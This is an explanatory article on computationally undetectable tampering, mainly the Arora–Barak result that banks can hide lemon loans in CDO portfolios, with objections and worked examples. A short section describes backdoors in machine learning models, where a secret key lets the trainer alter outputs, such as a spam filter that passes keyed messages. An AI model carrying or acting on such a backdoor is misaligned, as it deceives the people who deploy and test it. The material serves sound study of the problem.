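# Computationally undetectable tampering in financial derivatives and machine learning models

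## Background: bad assets, pooled loans and problems that are hard to solve

Computationally undetectable tampering is a change that the builder of a complicated object can make easily but that no test can find in a realistic time. The object may be a set of financial contracts or a machine learning model. Such tampering matters when one party builds something and another has to judge it by inspection, such as when a pension fund buys securities from the bank that assembled them, or a client installs a model that a contractor trained. Four Princeton researchers analyzed the financial case in 2009, and a group of cryptographers analyzed the machine learning case in 2022.

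The financial work challenged a belief that economists held for good reasons, that derivatives (contracts whose payoff depends on other assets) protect buyers from sellers who know more than they do. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012), a later version of the 2009 paper, attributes this belief to traditional economics. The problem that derivatives were supposed to ease goes back to an argument about used cars.

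### The market for lemons

Asymmetric information means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Suppose a used car in working order is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a lemon, which looks fine but is worth nothing. Only the sellers know which cars are lemons. A car picked at random is worth $800 on average, so a buyer will offer at most $800. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale, and buyers who realize this offer nothing.

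Those figures come from a shorter magazine version of the derivatives paper, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011). The original example, in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), has a harsher outcome. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same is true at every other price, so no cars sell. If owners, like buyers, couldn't tell a car's quality, cars would trade at between 1 and 1.5.

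Trade can continue if sellers want cash badly enough. In the $1,000 example, an owner who is moving across the country and values a working car at $800 will accept the buyer's offer. The magazine version calls that $200 gap the "lemon cost". For a financial product, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as the fall in expected payoff when lemons are present and the seller places them to his own advantage.

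Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. In finance, credit scores and rating agencies serve the same purpose. Sellers of financial assets can also pool them and sell only the safest part of the pool, a method with no obvious equivalent in the used-car market.

### Pools and tranches

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security whose payoff depends on how many loans in a pool default. For example, a bank might hold 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. At a default rate of 10%, the pool should bring in $90 million. The bank divides the claim on the pool's payments into two slices, or tranches. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives whatever is left, so the senior tranche loses nothing until the 21st default. If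 defaults are independent, which is a strong assumption, the chance of more than 20 is below one in a thousand.

Now suppose that the true default rate is either 10% or 15%, and only the bank knows which. The whole pool is worth $90 million at 10% and $85 million at 15%. Even at 15%, the senior tranche pays in full about 93% of the time and is worth about $79.85 million on average. (The magazine version, the source of this example, gives the chance of full payment as roughly 99.9%, but the binomial distribution gives 93%.) The bank therefore has private knowledge of a $5 million difference in the value of the pool, but of only about $150,000 in the value of the senior tranche.

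Buyers can also treat the bank's decision to keep the junior tranche as credible evidence that its loans are good. Suppose the bank wants cash and values a dollar of future income at 90 cents. If its loans default at 15%, it can sell the entire pool for $85 million. If they default at 10%, the pool still sells for only $85 million, because buyers assume the worst. The bank with the better loans therefore does better to sell the senior tranche for about $80 million and keep the junior one, which is worth $10 million, or $9 million after the discount, for a total of about $89 million. A bank with the worse loans gains nothing by doing the same. Its junior tranche would be worth about $5.15 million, or $4.6 million after the discount, for a total of $84.6 million, which is less than the $85 million it could get for the entire pool.

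The economist Peter DeMarzo's *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (drafted in 1997, published in 2005) generalizes the reasoning. In its model, each asset pays X + Z, where X is the part the seller can foresee and Z is risk nobody can foresee. The seller discounts future income by a factor δ below 1. Buyers take a large sale as a sign of a poor asset, so the owner of a good one has to hold some of it back. A seller who expects the asset to pay x sells the fraction (x/x₀)^(−1/(1−δ)), where x₀ is the lowest value x could have. With δ = 0.9, a seller whose x is 10% above x₀ sells only about 39% of the asset. The seller would rather have cash for the other 61% but cannot get a fair price for it.

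Pooling by itself makes this worse. An informed seller who owns the assets separately can sell a lot of the poor ones and little of the good ones, but a pool forces a single decision on all of them. Pooling the assets and then selling a senior tranche can help. If the Z's are independent and the pool is large, the unforeseeable risks average out, the tranche becomes nearly riskless, and the seller's private information has little effect on its value. Pooling does not help if the Z's all move together, however large the pool.

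Tranching greatly reduces the lemons problem but does not eliminate it. Arora and colleagues write that, under the theorem, the gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations goes to zero as the number of assets grows. That is right for the tranche on sale. But the seller's gain in DeMarzo's model never exceeds (1−δ)x₀ per asset, a ceiling that depends on the worst case, whereas a seller whose information was public would gain (1−δ) times the assets' true average value.

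DeMarzo's seller also puts every asset into a single pool. But a large bank issues many CDOs and chooses which loans go into each pool, so it can use what it knows about the loans to overload some pools with lemons. Whether a buyer can detect this depends on how much computation the buyer can do.

### Easy to make, hard to analyse

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size n of the input. An algorithm is called efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which take a millisecond on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. An algorithm that goes through every subset of 100 items needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would still need some 40 billion years. Because such limits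 apply to the most sophisticated investment bank as well as the amateur, Arora and colleagues regard them as a milder departure from economists' usual picture of rational buyers than they may seem.

Some tasks are easy in one direction and seem to be hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 on paper and get 39,888,977, but someone who sees only the product has to search for the two factors. That search is short for an eight-digit number. For an n-digit number, Arora and colleagues write that computer scientists at the time believed it required roughly exp(n^(1/3)) time, though the precise function is more complicated. A person with a pen and a few coin flips can therefore produce a 1,000-digit number and be the only one who knows its factors.

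They turn this into a contract, the "factoring derivative". Its text contains a 1,000-digit number, and it pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller, who chose the factors, can estimate the contract's value about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment, but the buyer cannot. A toy version with the small number above, counting only prime factors, shows what the buyer doesn't know. Since 39,888,977 ends in 7, its two prime factors must end either in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9. If forecasters expect unemployment of about 3%, the contract is valuable if the factors end in 3 and 9 and close to worthless if they end in 1 and 7. The buyer can find out which only by factoring the number.

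Nobody trades such a contract, but it is instructive because the seller has concealed nothing in the ordinary sense. Every term is written in the contract, so a rule requiring fuller disclosure would not help the buyer.

### Planted problems

Hiding tampering requires a problem that is hard on average, which is a stronger condition than being hard in the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs, which may be rare and contrived. It is hard on average if efficient algorithms fail on typical inputs drawn from a stated random source. For example, half of all whole numbers are easy to find a factor of because they are even, while the hard cases are products of two large random primes. A seller who wants to hide something needs a method that reliably produces hard cases together with their answers.

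Planted problems supply such recipes. The task is to tell a purely random object from one in which somebody has hidden a structure. The standard example is the hidden clique, where a clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else. Suppose that in a network of a million people, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. This network almost certainly has no clique of even 40 people. If somebody then chooses 200 people at random and introduces them all to one another, an investigator with unlimited time could check every group of 200, find the planted one, and be practically certain that it did not arise by chance.

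An investigator could instead count each person's acquaintances, which is faster. Each person knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500. Belonging to the planted clique adds about 100, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. A planted clique of 10,000 would add about 5,000 to each member's count, enough to reveal it. In general, for n people, cliques larger than about 2 log₂ n do not arise by chance, but the long-established efficient methods only find planted cliques with roughly √n members or more. The hidden clique conjecture is that no efficient method can find cliques far smaller than √n.

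Cryptographers call this kind of concealment computational indistinguishability. Two random sources have this property if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. A test is any procedure that takes an object and outputs yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting yes on the two sources. An advantage is negligible if, for large enough inputs, it is smaller than one divided by any fixed power of the input size. Arora and colleagues adapt the idea to a market. Two ways of constructing a product are indistinguishable up to ε if every buyer limited to efficient computation has average price estimates for the two that differ by less than ε.

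Statistically undetectable tampering meets a stricter standard: even unlimited computation can detect it with at most a small advantage over guessing. The planted clique of 200 does not meet this standard, because the network contains all the evidence needed to detect it and the investigator only lacks the time to find it.

### Hardness as an assumption

The hidden clique conjecture and the claim that factoring is hard are both hardness assumptions, unproved beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. The evidence for them is mostly that capable people have tried to find such algorithms and failed. A proof that factoring is hard would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But P ≠ NP does not imply that factoring is hard, because it concerns the worst case and could be true even if every planted problem were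 easy.

Beliefs of this sort can turn out to be wrong, and some of them have become harder to defend in 2026. Arora and colleagues wrote that "no computational device in the universe" could factor a 1,000-digit product in any plausible time. That claim should now be read with its date in mind, though not because of the factoring record set in September 2026. Stephen Weis set that record by using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software, which factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The number has 270 digits, and the work involved no new algorithm, as *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out.

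In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA, which relies on factoring, or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It is not yet publicly known whether factoring itself has become easier.

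Lattice problems, which cryptographers had adopted partly because they seemed safe from quantum computers, now also look less secure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves two structured kinds of lattice problem in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial time. The algorithm is still too slow to use in practice. NIST (2026), the American standards body, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but it wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. These developments do not affect the derivatives result, which uses factoring only as an illustration. Its theorems assume that a planted problem in random graphs is hard.

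### Models and backdoors

A machine learning model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train it, a developer runs it on examples, measures its errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this until the model performs well on new examples. No one chooses the weights individually, and reading them seldom reveals why the model gives a particular answer. Many organisations leave the training to someone else and judge the model by testing it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret, called the backdoor key, change the model's output at will. A spam filter with a backdoor might sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any message that its trainer has altered with the key.

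## Hiding bad assets in a portfolio of derivatives (2009–2010)

Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge analyzed what happens when a bank with too many loans for a single CDO decides which loans go into each pool. They circulated a working paper in October 2009 and presented a shorter version at a conference in Beijing the following January. The model below follows the 2012 revision of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, which defines some terms more carefully and reaches the same results.

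### The loans and the CDOs

The bank's loans fall into N classes of C similar loans each, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in a good class default half the time, and each pays 1/C if it does not default, so the class pays 1/2 on average. Loans in a lemon class always default, so the class pays nothing. Loans from different classes default independently. Real mortgages default far less than half the time, but this rate keeps the arithmetic simple, and the results require only a clear gap between good classes and lemons.

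The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n, so it averages n. Only the bank knows how many classes are lemons and which ones. Buyers know everything else the bank knows, including every probability in the model and which loans are in each pool.

The bank sorts the loans into M pools of D loans each, so MD = NC. Each loan in a pool comes from a different class. On each pool the bank sells a binary CDO, a version of a senior tranche that pays a fixed amount V if at most (D + b)/2 loans default and nothing if more do. The number b sets the safety margin. When the CDO has to pay, at least (D − b)/2 loans have survived. V equals the payments from that many loans, or (D − b)/(2D) × N/M, so the bank can always cover it.

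Suppose there are 10,000 classes, 1,000 pools and 400 loans in each pool, so each class has 40 loans. Suppose 500 classes are lemons, the most that buyers think possible, so n = 250. A CDO fails if more than 230 of its loans default, which corresponds to b = 60. Each CDO promises 4.25 units, where one unit is what a class pays if none of its loans default. The whole portfolio promises 4,250 units.

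### Why about √D lemons spoil a pool

Without lemons, the number of defaults in a pool behaves like the number of heads in 400 coin tosses. It averages 200, with a standard deviation of √D/2 = 10. The limit of 230 is three standard deviations above the average, so a CDO fails about 0.1% of the time.

Replacing a good loan with a lemon adds half a default on average, because the good loan would have defaulted half the time. Replacing √D = 20 loans therefore adds 10 defaults, a full standard deviation, although the lemons make up only 5% of the pool. In a pool of 10,000 loans, replacing 100 loans, or 1% of the pool, also adds one standard deviation. The 2009 working paper compares this to an election in which everyone votes at random. Among n voters, a bloc of about √n who all vote the same way has a good chance of deciding the result.

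In the example, 5% of the classes are lemons, so a randomly filled pool contains about 20 of them. Such a pool averages 210 defaults, and its CDO fails about 2% of the time. If the bank slips 20 extra lemons into the pool, the average rises to about 220, one standard deviation below the limit, and the CDO fails about 13% of the time.

### Why the seller concentrates the lemons

The number of CDOs that fail depends on how the bank distributes its bad loans, or lemons, among the pools. In the example it has 500 × 40 = 20,000 lemons, an average of 20 for each of the 1,000 pools. If every pool gets exactly 20, about 18 CDOs fail on average. If half the pools get 40 and the rest get none, about 68 fail. With 80 lemons in each of 250 pools, about 215 fail. Concentrating them further wastes lemons on pools that are already almost certain to fail. With 100 in each of 200 pools, only about 198 fail.

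This is because a pool's probability of failure barely changes while its expected defaults are well below the limit, climbs steeply near the limit, and then levels off near 100%. Arora and colleagues show that the bank does best to give each pool either no lemons or about k√D of them, where k is a constant that depends on the safety margin and is about 4 in the example. They call the group of m overloaded pools the booby trap.

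The bank keeps the difference between what the loans pay in and what the CDOs pay out. The loans pay the same total however the bank arranges them, so the bank gains every unit the buyers lose. With 80 lemons in each of 250 pools, the buyers lose about 900 units on average compared with a lemon-free portfolio. They would lose 250 if they bought all the loans instead. But a buyer who compared the pools' contents would notice that all 250 draw heavily on the same 500 classes, so the bank needs a trap that the buyer cannot find.

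### Finding the trap is a planted problem

The search is easier to picture as a graph with a dot for each pool along the top and a dot for each class along the bottom. A line connects a pool to a class if the pool contains a loan from that class, so every pool has D lines. A booby trap is a dense subgraph, meaning a set of m pools and a set of 2n classes with more lines between them than chance would produce.

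A buyer who knew the lemon classes could find the trap by counting how many lines run from each pool to those classes. The buyer does not know them, so both sets have to be found at once. The task is to tell apart two ways of generating the graph:

- In the honest version, R, each pool connects to D classes chosen at random.
- In the rigged version, P, the bank first picks m pools and 2n classes at random. Each of the m pools gets D − d random classes and then d more from the chosen 2n. The other pools get random classes, with a small adjustment so that the lemon classes do not appear more often than the rest.

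Because of that adjustment, counting how many pools each class appears in does not reveal which classes are lemons. In the example, every class appears in about 40 pools, whether or not it is a lemon.

This is the planted dense subgraph problem, a relative of the hidden clique problem in which the planted group merely has more connections than usual. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes the difficulty to the fact that finding the densest subgraph is NP-complete, meaning as hard in the worst case as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Worst-case hardness alone would not protect the bank. In a comment under the post, Barak points out that the result rests on a stronger assumption about average-case hardness, which covers exactly the graphs the bank would generate.

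The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish R from P with any fixed advantage, however small, as long as the sizes meet these conditions:

- N = o(MD)
- (md²/n)² = o(MD²/N)
- n is at least N^(0.5+δ) and m is at least M^(0.5+δ), for some fixed δ above 0
- d is about √D, ignoring logarithmic factors

The notation f = o(g) means that f becomes negligible compared with g as the sizes grow. The 2009 working paper listed only the first two conditions. Arora and colleagues describe their assumption as almost the strongest one consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and note that better algorithms would shrink the losses they derive. The related clique problem was still unsolved in September 2026, when *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported that no efficient method was known for cliques far smaller than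 √n.

### How large an undetected trap can be

The second condition limits the size of the trap and comes from comparing the contents of pools. Two honest pools in the example have D²/N = 16 classes in common on average, give or take 4. Two rigged pools each have 20 extra lemons from the same 500 classes, so they have about 0.8 more classes in common on average, which is too small a difference to detect in a single pair.

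A buyer can combine the evidence from all pairs, though, for example by squaring each pair's departure from 16 and adding up the results over the half a million pairs of pools. Even for honest portfolios, this total varies by chance. A single squared departure varies by about 23, and these variations partly cancel when added, so the total varies by about 23 × √500,000, or roughly 16,000. In general, the chance variation is about MD²/N.

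If the bank rigs 80 pools, those pools form about 3,200 pairs and add only about 2,000 to the total, which is too little to notice.

The second condition makes this comparison without the constants. Its left side, (md²/n)², is eight times what the rigged pairs add, and its right side is the chance variation. With 20 extra lemons per pool, the two sides are equal at about 79 rigged pools, which is a rough guide to where detection starts to become possible. When d is √D, the condition reduces to m being well below n√(M/N).

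Arora and colleagues also checked other methods, including semidefinite programming, an efficient technique for bounding quantities that are hard to compute exactly. It gives an upper limit on how many lines any group of m pools and 2n classes can have. For a random graph of the example's size, that limit is about 4,000. The trap has about 3,100 lines, so the method doesn't detect it. Rating agencies at the time used Monte Carlo simulation, a much weaker method that draws defaults at random many times and averages the payoffs. In his comment on the Princeton post, Barak notes that simulation misses planted subgraphs. A simulation that picks lemon classes at random has practically no chance of picking the planted ones.

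The bank can also use fewer pools and put more lemons in each. The following figures, calculated for the example, show the maximum number of pools the condition allows and how much the trap adds to the buyers' expected loss. The added loss accounts for the other pools becoming slightly safer.

| Extra lemons per rigged pool | Most rigged pools | Chance that a rigged CDO fails | Added loss (units) |
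|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 13% | 22 |
| 40 | 20 | 44% | 28 |
| 120 | 2 | almost 100% | 6 |

Doubling the lemons in a pool cuts the permitted number of overloaded pools to a quarter, so heavy overloading is unprofitable. Lemons spread at random cost the buyers about 80 units. The most harmful overloading raises that loss to about 108, which is still less than the 250 they would lose by buying the loans directly.

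### Why an unlimited buyer is safe

A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every possible set of 2n classes to see whether any group of m pools draws on it too heavily. If the search finds nothing, the buyer knows there is no trap, even without learning which classes are lemons. No real buyer could do this search in the example, because there are about 10⁸⁶⁰ such sets.

This works only if honest portfolios almost never contain a trap by accident. To prove that they don't, the first step is to bound the probability for one group of m pools and one group of n classes. These would have about mnD/N lines between them by chance. If d/D is much larger than n/N, the probability that they have md lines instead is at most (N + M)^(−εmd) for some constant ε. The second step is to account for every choice of groups. There are at most (N + M)^(n+m) choices, so if md is much larger than n +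 m, the probability that any of them is that dense is still close to zero.

The example is too small for this guarantee. For any 80 pools in an honest portfolio of this size, some set of 500 classes supplies an average of about 44 loans per pool. The rigged pools contain only about 40 lemons each, so an exhaustive search for overloaded groups would raise a false alarm on every honest portfolio. The example shows how lemons spoil pools and how chance variation hides them, but the difference between buyers with limited and unlimited computing power appears only in much larger portfolios.

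### The lemon cost and the cost of complexity

In symbols, the lemon cost of a product F is

Δ = E[F with no lemons] − min E[F with 2n lemon classes],

where E is the expected payoff and the minimum runs over every way of placing the lemons. If the bank sells the loans directly, 2n classes that would each have paid 1/2 now pay nothing, so the lemon cost is n.

The cost of complexity is the part of the lemon cost that buyers bear because they cannot tell two kinds of product apart. It equals the largest possible value of E[Δ under P] − E[Δ under R], where R is the honest construction and P is any other construction that efficient buyers cannot distinguish from R. It would be zero if buyers could detect every harmful change.

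The theorem gives the lemon cost for each kind of product, assuming that the planted dense subgraph problem is hard. The table's entries leave out constants and smaller terms. Buyers with limited computing power bear the cost in the last column, because they can't rule out that the seller has hidden bad assets in the product.

| Product | No booby trap | Largest undetectable booby trap |
|---|---|---|
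| Loans sold directly | n | n |
| Binary CDO | n·N/(M√D) | n√(N/M) |
| Tranched CDO | n·N/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | close to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | close to 0 | n√(N/(MD)) |

The binary CDO's second entry, the cost with a trap, is the number of pools the bank can rig, about n√(M/N), times the buyers' loss from each failure, about N/M. This gives n√(N/M). If there are many more classes than pools, this exceeds n, and buyers would have been better off with the loans themselves. The first entry, the cost without a trap, is below n if M√D is much larger than N. Both conditions can hold at once. For example, if M = N^0.8, D = N^0.5 and n = N^0.7, the cost is n/N^0.05 without a trap and n·N^0.1 with one.

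Those powers grow slowly, and the constants missing from the formulas matter. For the example portfolio, the formulas give 125 and 790 units, while the costs calculated above are about 80 and 108. With a safety margin of 3√D, the constant in front of n√(N/M) is between about 1/35 and 1/12, depending on how strictly the detection condition is read. The bank would therefore need at least 150 times as many classes as CDOs before the trap cost buyers more than n. Arora and colleagues write that most of their asymptotic effects are already significant "at magnitude of thousands", but this one is not.

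Ordinary tranched CDOs are much less vulnerable. When defaults pass the limit, the senior tranche loses only the payments from defaults beyond it, not the whole amount. In the example, the lemon cost of the tranched version is about 2 units with random pools and about 3 with 80 rigged ones. A trap multiplies the cost by √(MD/N) in theory, but the cost always stays below n. Tranching therefore still helps buyers with limited computing power, though less than economists had thought. The claim that derivatives make the lemons problem worse applies to the all-or-nothing products. Arora and colleagues argue that real products can behave like all-or-nothing ones, since even a small loss may trigger a rating downgrade, a sharp fall in price or a lawsuit.

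A CDO-squared is a CDO whose assets are other CDOs. In the binary version, the bank combines all M binary CDOs into one product that pays N/4 if fewer than T of them fail. A trap of m pools raises the expected number of failures by roughly m, and the bank sets T halfway between the expected numbers for the honest and rigged products. If m is much larger than MD/√N, the number of failures rarely varies enough by chance to cross T. The honest product then almost always pays, while the rigged one almost never does, so buyers can lose the entire N/4.

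Arora and colleagues illustrate this with M = n = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, m = N^0.7 and d = 6√D, but these sizes need a small correction. Both sides of the detection condition grow as N^0.4, so the left side does not become negligible relative to the right, as the assumption requires. Reducing m to N^0.69 fixes this and does not change the conclusion.

### What happens when buyers expect a trap

Buyers who know that banks can hide bad assets in derivatives will lower their offers to every bank, including honest ones. Arora and colleagues calculate the effect using DeMarzo's signaling model, where a seller shows confidence by keeping part of the product. In their illustration, the seller values a dollar of future income at 90 cents, and 10% of its asset classes are lemons. They measure the seller's loss from asymmetric information as a share of N, with each good class now worth 1.

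The seller loses 6.2% by selling the loans directly, but only 1% by putting them all into one tranched CDO. With many binary CDOs, the loss is 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% if their computing power is limited, nearly as bad as the 9% loss from selling nothing. Limited buyers have to allow for payoffs anywhere from 0.6N to 0.8N, instead of 0.75N to 0.76N, so the seller has to keep much more of the product to prove its quality and ends up selling about 6% of it.

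These ranges are illustrative assumptions. The calculation places the seller at the top of each range, although a seller with an average number of lemons belongs nearer the middle. At the midpoints, the losses are about 1.9% and 7.5%, so a seller facing limited buyers still does worse than by selling the loans directly. The analysis also assumes that the seller keeps the same share of every CDO. Arora and colleagues conjecture that this is the seller's best strategy and give two supporting examples but no proof.

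An honest bank could avoid this problem by proving that its portfolio contains no trap, but no simple way to do so is known. A short proof can show that a trap exists, since anyone shown the right pools and classes can count the lines between them. There is no obvious equivalent for showing that a trap is absent. For some sizes, not every trap-free portfolio can have a short proof of this unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

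### Detection before and after the payoff

The buyer has more evidence of tampering after learning which loans defaulted, and in the simplest model that evidence is decisive. All 40 loans in a lemon class default. The probability of this happening in a good class is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the chance that any of the 9,500 good classes looks like a lemon is less than one in 100 million. The buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes and count how many each pool contains. Honest pools contain about 20, give or take 4, and rigged pools contain about 40.

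Even without the list, a wide safety margin can expose the bank's tampering. If CDOs that weren't rigged almost never fail, nearly all the failed ones were rigged.

The bank can keep the tampering hidden after the derivatives pay off only if lemons are less obvious. Arora and colleagues describe a version in which each class has its own default rate. For good classes the rate is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%, and for lemons anything from 50% to 80%. Lemons still default more often on average (65% against 50%), which is enough to spoil a pool. But half of the good classes, about 4,750 in the example, also have rates above 50% and would look just like the 500 lemons.

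The evidence that such a trap stays hidden after the payoff is weaker than the evidence that it is hidden beforehand. Arora and colleagues do not derive the after-payoff result from their main assumption. They use a different model, in which pools vary in size and the planted lines are added to the ordinary ones. A buyer in this model can easily tell that something is wrong by counting lines, but may still be unable to find the rigged pools. They prove that if finding these pools is hard before the payoff, it remains hard once the buyer knows which assets paid. The proof takes a graph whose planted assets all default and adds new assets that all pay out. Anyone who could find the trap using the payoffs could use this construction to find it without them.

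The bank also has to use a narrower safety margin, such as b = 3√D, so that enough honest CDOs fail for the rigged ones to go unnoticed among them. The narrower margin makes even honest binary CDOs more sensitive to lemons, adding a term εn√D to their lemon cost, where ε is a small constant. For large enough pools, this term alone exceeds n.

A law that let buyers return bad derivatives, as some laws do for bad cars, would be hard to enforce if the tampering stayed hidden. In *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the slides for a talk on the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues conclude that a buyer would seemingly have no way to prove in court that the seller had cheated. The buyer would know that the CDOs had failed unusually often but could not show which pools the bank had rigged. The slides also mention that a different payoff formula could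 make tampering detectable.

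## Objections to the derivatives result and designs that prevent the tampering (2009–2014)

Computer scientists and finance professionals began raising objections within days of the derivatives paper's release in October 2009. Some doubted that tampering is so hard to detect, and others doubted that a bank could tamper with derivatives or would want to. A few suggested derivative designs that would prevent it.

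### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Finding the densest subgraph is hard in the worst case, but the operations researcher Mike Trick pointed out in response to the paper that computers solve many such problems every day, because the cases that come up in practice are often easy. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post from the time, gives the same reply as Barak, that the paper's hardness assumption is about average cases. The blogger planned to publish code for generating tampered portfolios so that readers could try to find the traps.

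The computer scientist Richard Lipton raised narrower doubts in *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009). He pointed out that a problem can become easier when somebody has planted the solution, as had happened with related problems. A buyer might also need only an approximate answer, since a rough estimate of the densest group's density could be enough to expose a trap. Arora replied under the post that researchers believed these easier versions were intractable too, and Lipton agreed that the problems were probably quite hard.

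Neither side had a proof. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the magazine version of the paper, calls the assumption plausible but less standard than P ≠ NP, and possibly false.

### Portfolios of real size

An exponential-time method can be fast enough if the input is small. Keith Irwin, a reader of the Princeton CITP post, objected that nobody had measured how long the search would take for CDOs that banks had sold. Barak conceded that he and his colleagues had not studied real derivatives in detail, but argued that if pricing is intractable in a simple model, real-world complications should only make it harder.

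That defence is only partly convincing. A method that could price every portfolio would also have to price the simple ones, so no efficient method can price them all. But buyers only need a method that works on the portfolios banks sell. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that banks try to assemble diversified pools rather than choosing them at random. This extra structure might help to hide a trap or to expose one.

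Arora conceded more in his reply to Lipton, writing that at moderate sizes there are probably ways around the difficulty. He gave two reasons why buyers were still at risk. Rating agencies relied on simulations that would miss tampering even when better methods could find it, and the market was so opaque that a buyer had little chance of learning which assets were in which products. Both were real weaknesses in 2009, but better software and fuller disclosure would fix them, whereas the theorem is supposed to describe a problem that would remain even with those measures.

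The effect is also smaller at realistic sizes than the theorem's formulas suggest. Princeton CITP illustrated the result with a bank that builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 asset classes. When the two numbers are equal, the formula for the largest undetectable trap in binary CDOs, n√(N/M), gives a cost of n, the same as the cost of lemons in loans sold directly. But the formula omits a constant factor of at most about 1/12, so the trap would add no more than about a twelfth of that cost.

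### Whether a bank could plant a trap and get away with it

To tamper with the derivatives, the bank has to know which assets are lemons and choose which pool each one goes into. In *Computational Complexity and Financial Derivatives* (UVAstudent, 2010), a thread on a forum for quantitative analysts, one participant asked how this would benefit the employee who designs the product, since an employee who knew that losses would be higher than everyone expected could not claim a bonus for it without revealing the secret. The participant added that designers might tamper subconsciously. UVAstudent answered that subconscious tampering would not be a problem, because the lemons would then be spread among the derivatives.

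A bank that cheats could also lose its reputation. In their conference slides, Arora and colleagues accept that reputation can solve any lemons problem, but treat it as outside their model. They also quote Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

Reputation protects buyers only if they notice the cheating, and a reader of Lipton's post suggested they could do so by comparing their results. The example portfolio of 1,000 CDOs and 10,000 asset classes supports this. With the most lemons that buyers think possible, about 20 CDOs fail if the pools are random, and about 27 fail if the bank plants the most harmful trap that the detection condition allows. Chance alone moves the total by 4 or 5, so a single portfolio is weak evidence of cheating. Over ten such portfolios,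 the excess would be about 65 failures, while chance would move the total by only about 14. Buyers who trusted their own estimates of the default rates could therefore detect a bank that cheated repeatedly, even if nobody could identify the rigged pools.

### All-or-nothing payoffs

The largest losses in the theory come from binary CDOs, but most real CDOs have tranches. One reader of the Princeton CITP post argued that hidden lemons cannot hurt senior investors, because junior investors take the first losses wherever the lemons are. Another replied that the bank overloads whole CDOs with lemons, so the losses can use up the junior tranche and reach the senior one.

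The second reader is right about how the trap works, but in the example portfolio it costs senior investors only about one extra unit out of 4,250 promised. The objection therefore holds for ordinary tranched CDOs, but not for products that behave like binary CDOs.

### Evidence from the financial crisis

The paper does not show that banks tampered with their derivatives before 2008. Arora and colleagues write that most analyses blame the crisis on faulty pricing models and are probably correct. They ask instead whether buyers would be safe if their models were accurate. They also warn that historical data could hardly test the effect, because the tampering may stay hidden even after the losses and there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades.

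Sellers did face accusations of choosing bad assets on purpose. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* cites the best-known case, a derivative called Abacus. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with the short-seller Paulson to select particularly bad mortgages for Abacus. Two European banks bought tranches without knowing how Goldman had made the selection, and lost almost $1 billion within months. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2019) writes more generally that sellers appear to have packed lemons into CDOs without buyers' knowledge, citing Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*.

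These accounts suggest that some sellers had the knowledge and the motive, but they are not evidence of a booby trap, which is a pattern spread over many pools that no efficient test can find. The Abacus buyers had enough computing power but lacked a fact that the seller could have disclosed in one sentence.

### Why an honest bank cannot prove its innocence

An honest bank would like to give buyers a certificate, which is a short, easily checked proof that its portfolio has no trap. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short, easily checked proof, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. The question of whether a portfolio contains a trap is in NP, because a trap is easy to confirm once someone points it out. Irwin asked whether it is also in coNP, which would mean that every honest bank's portfolio has a certificate.

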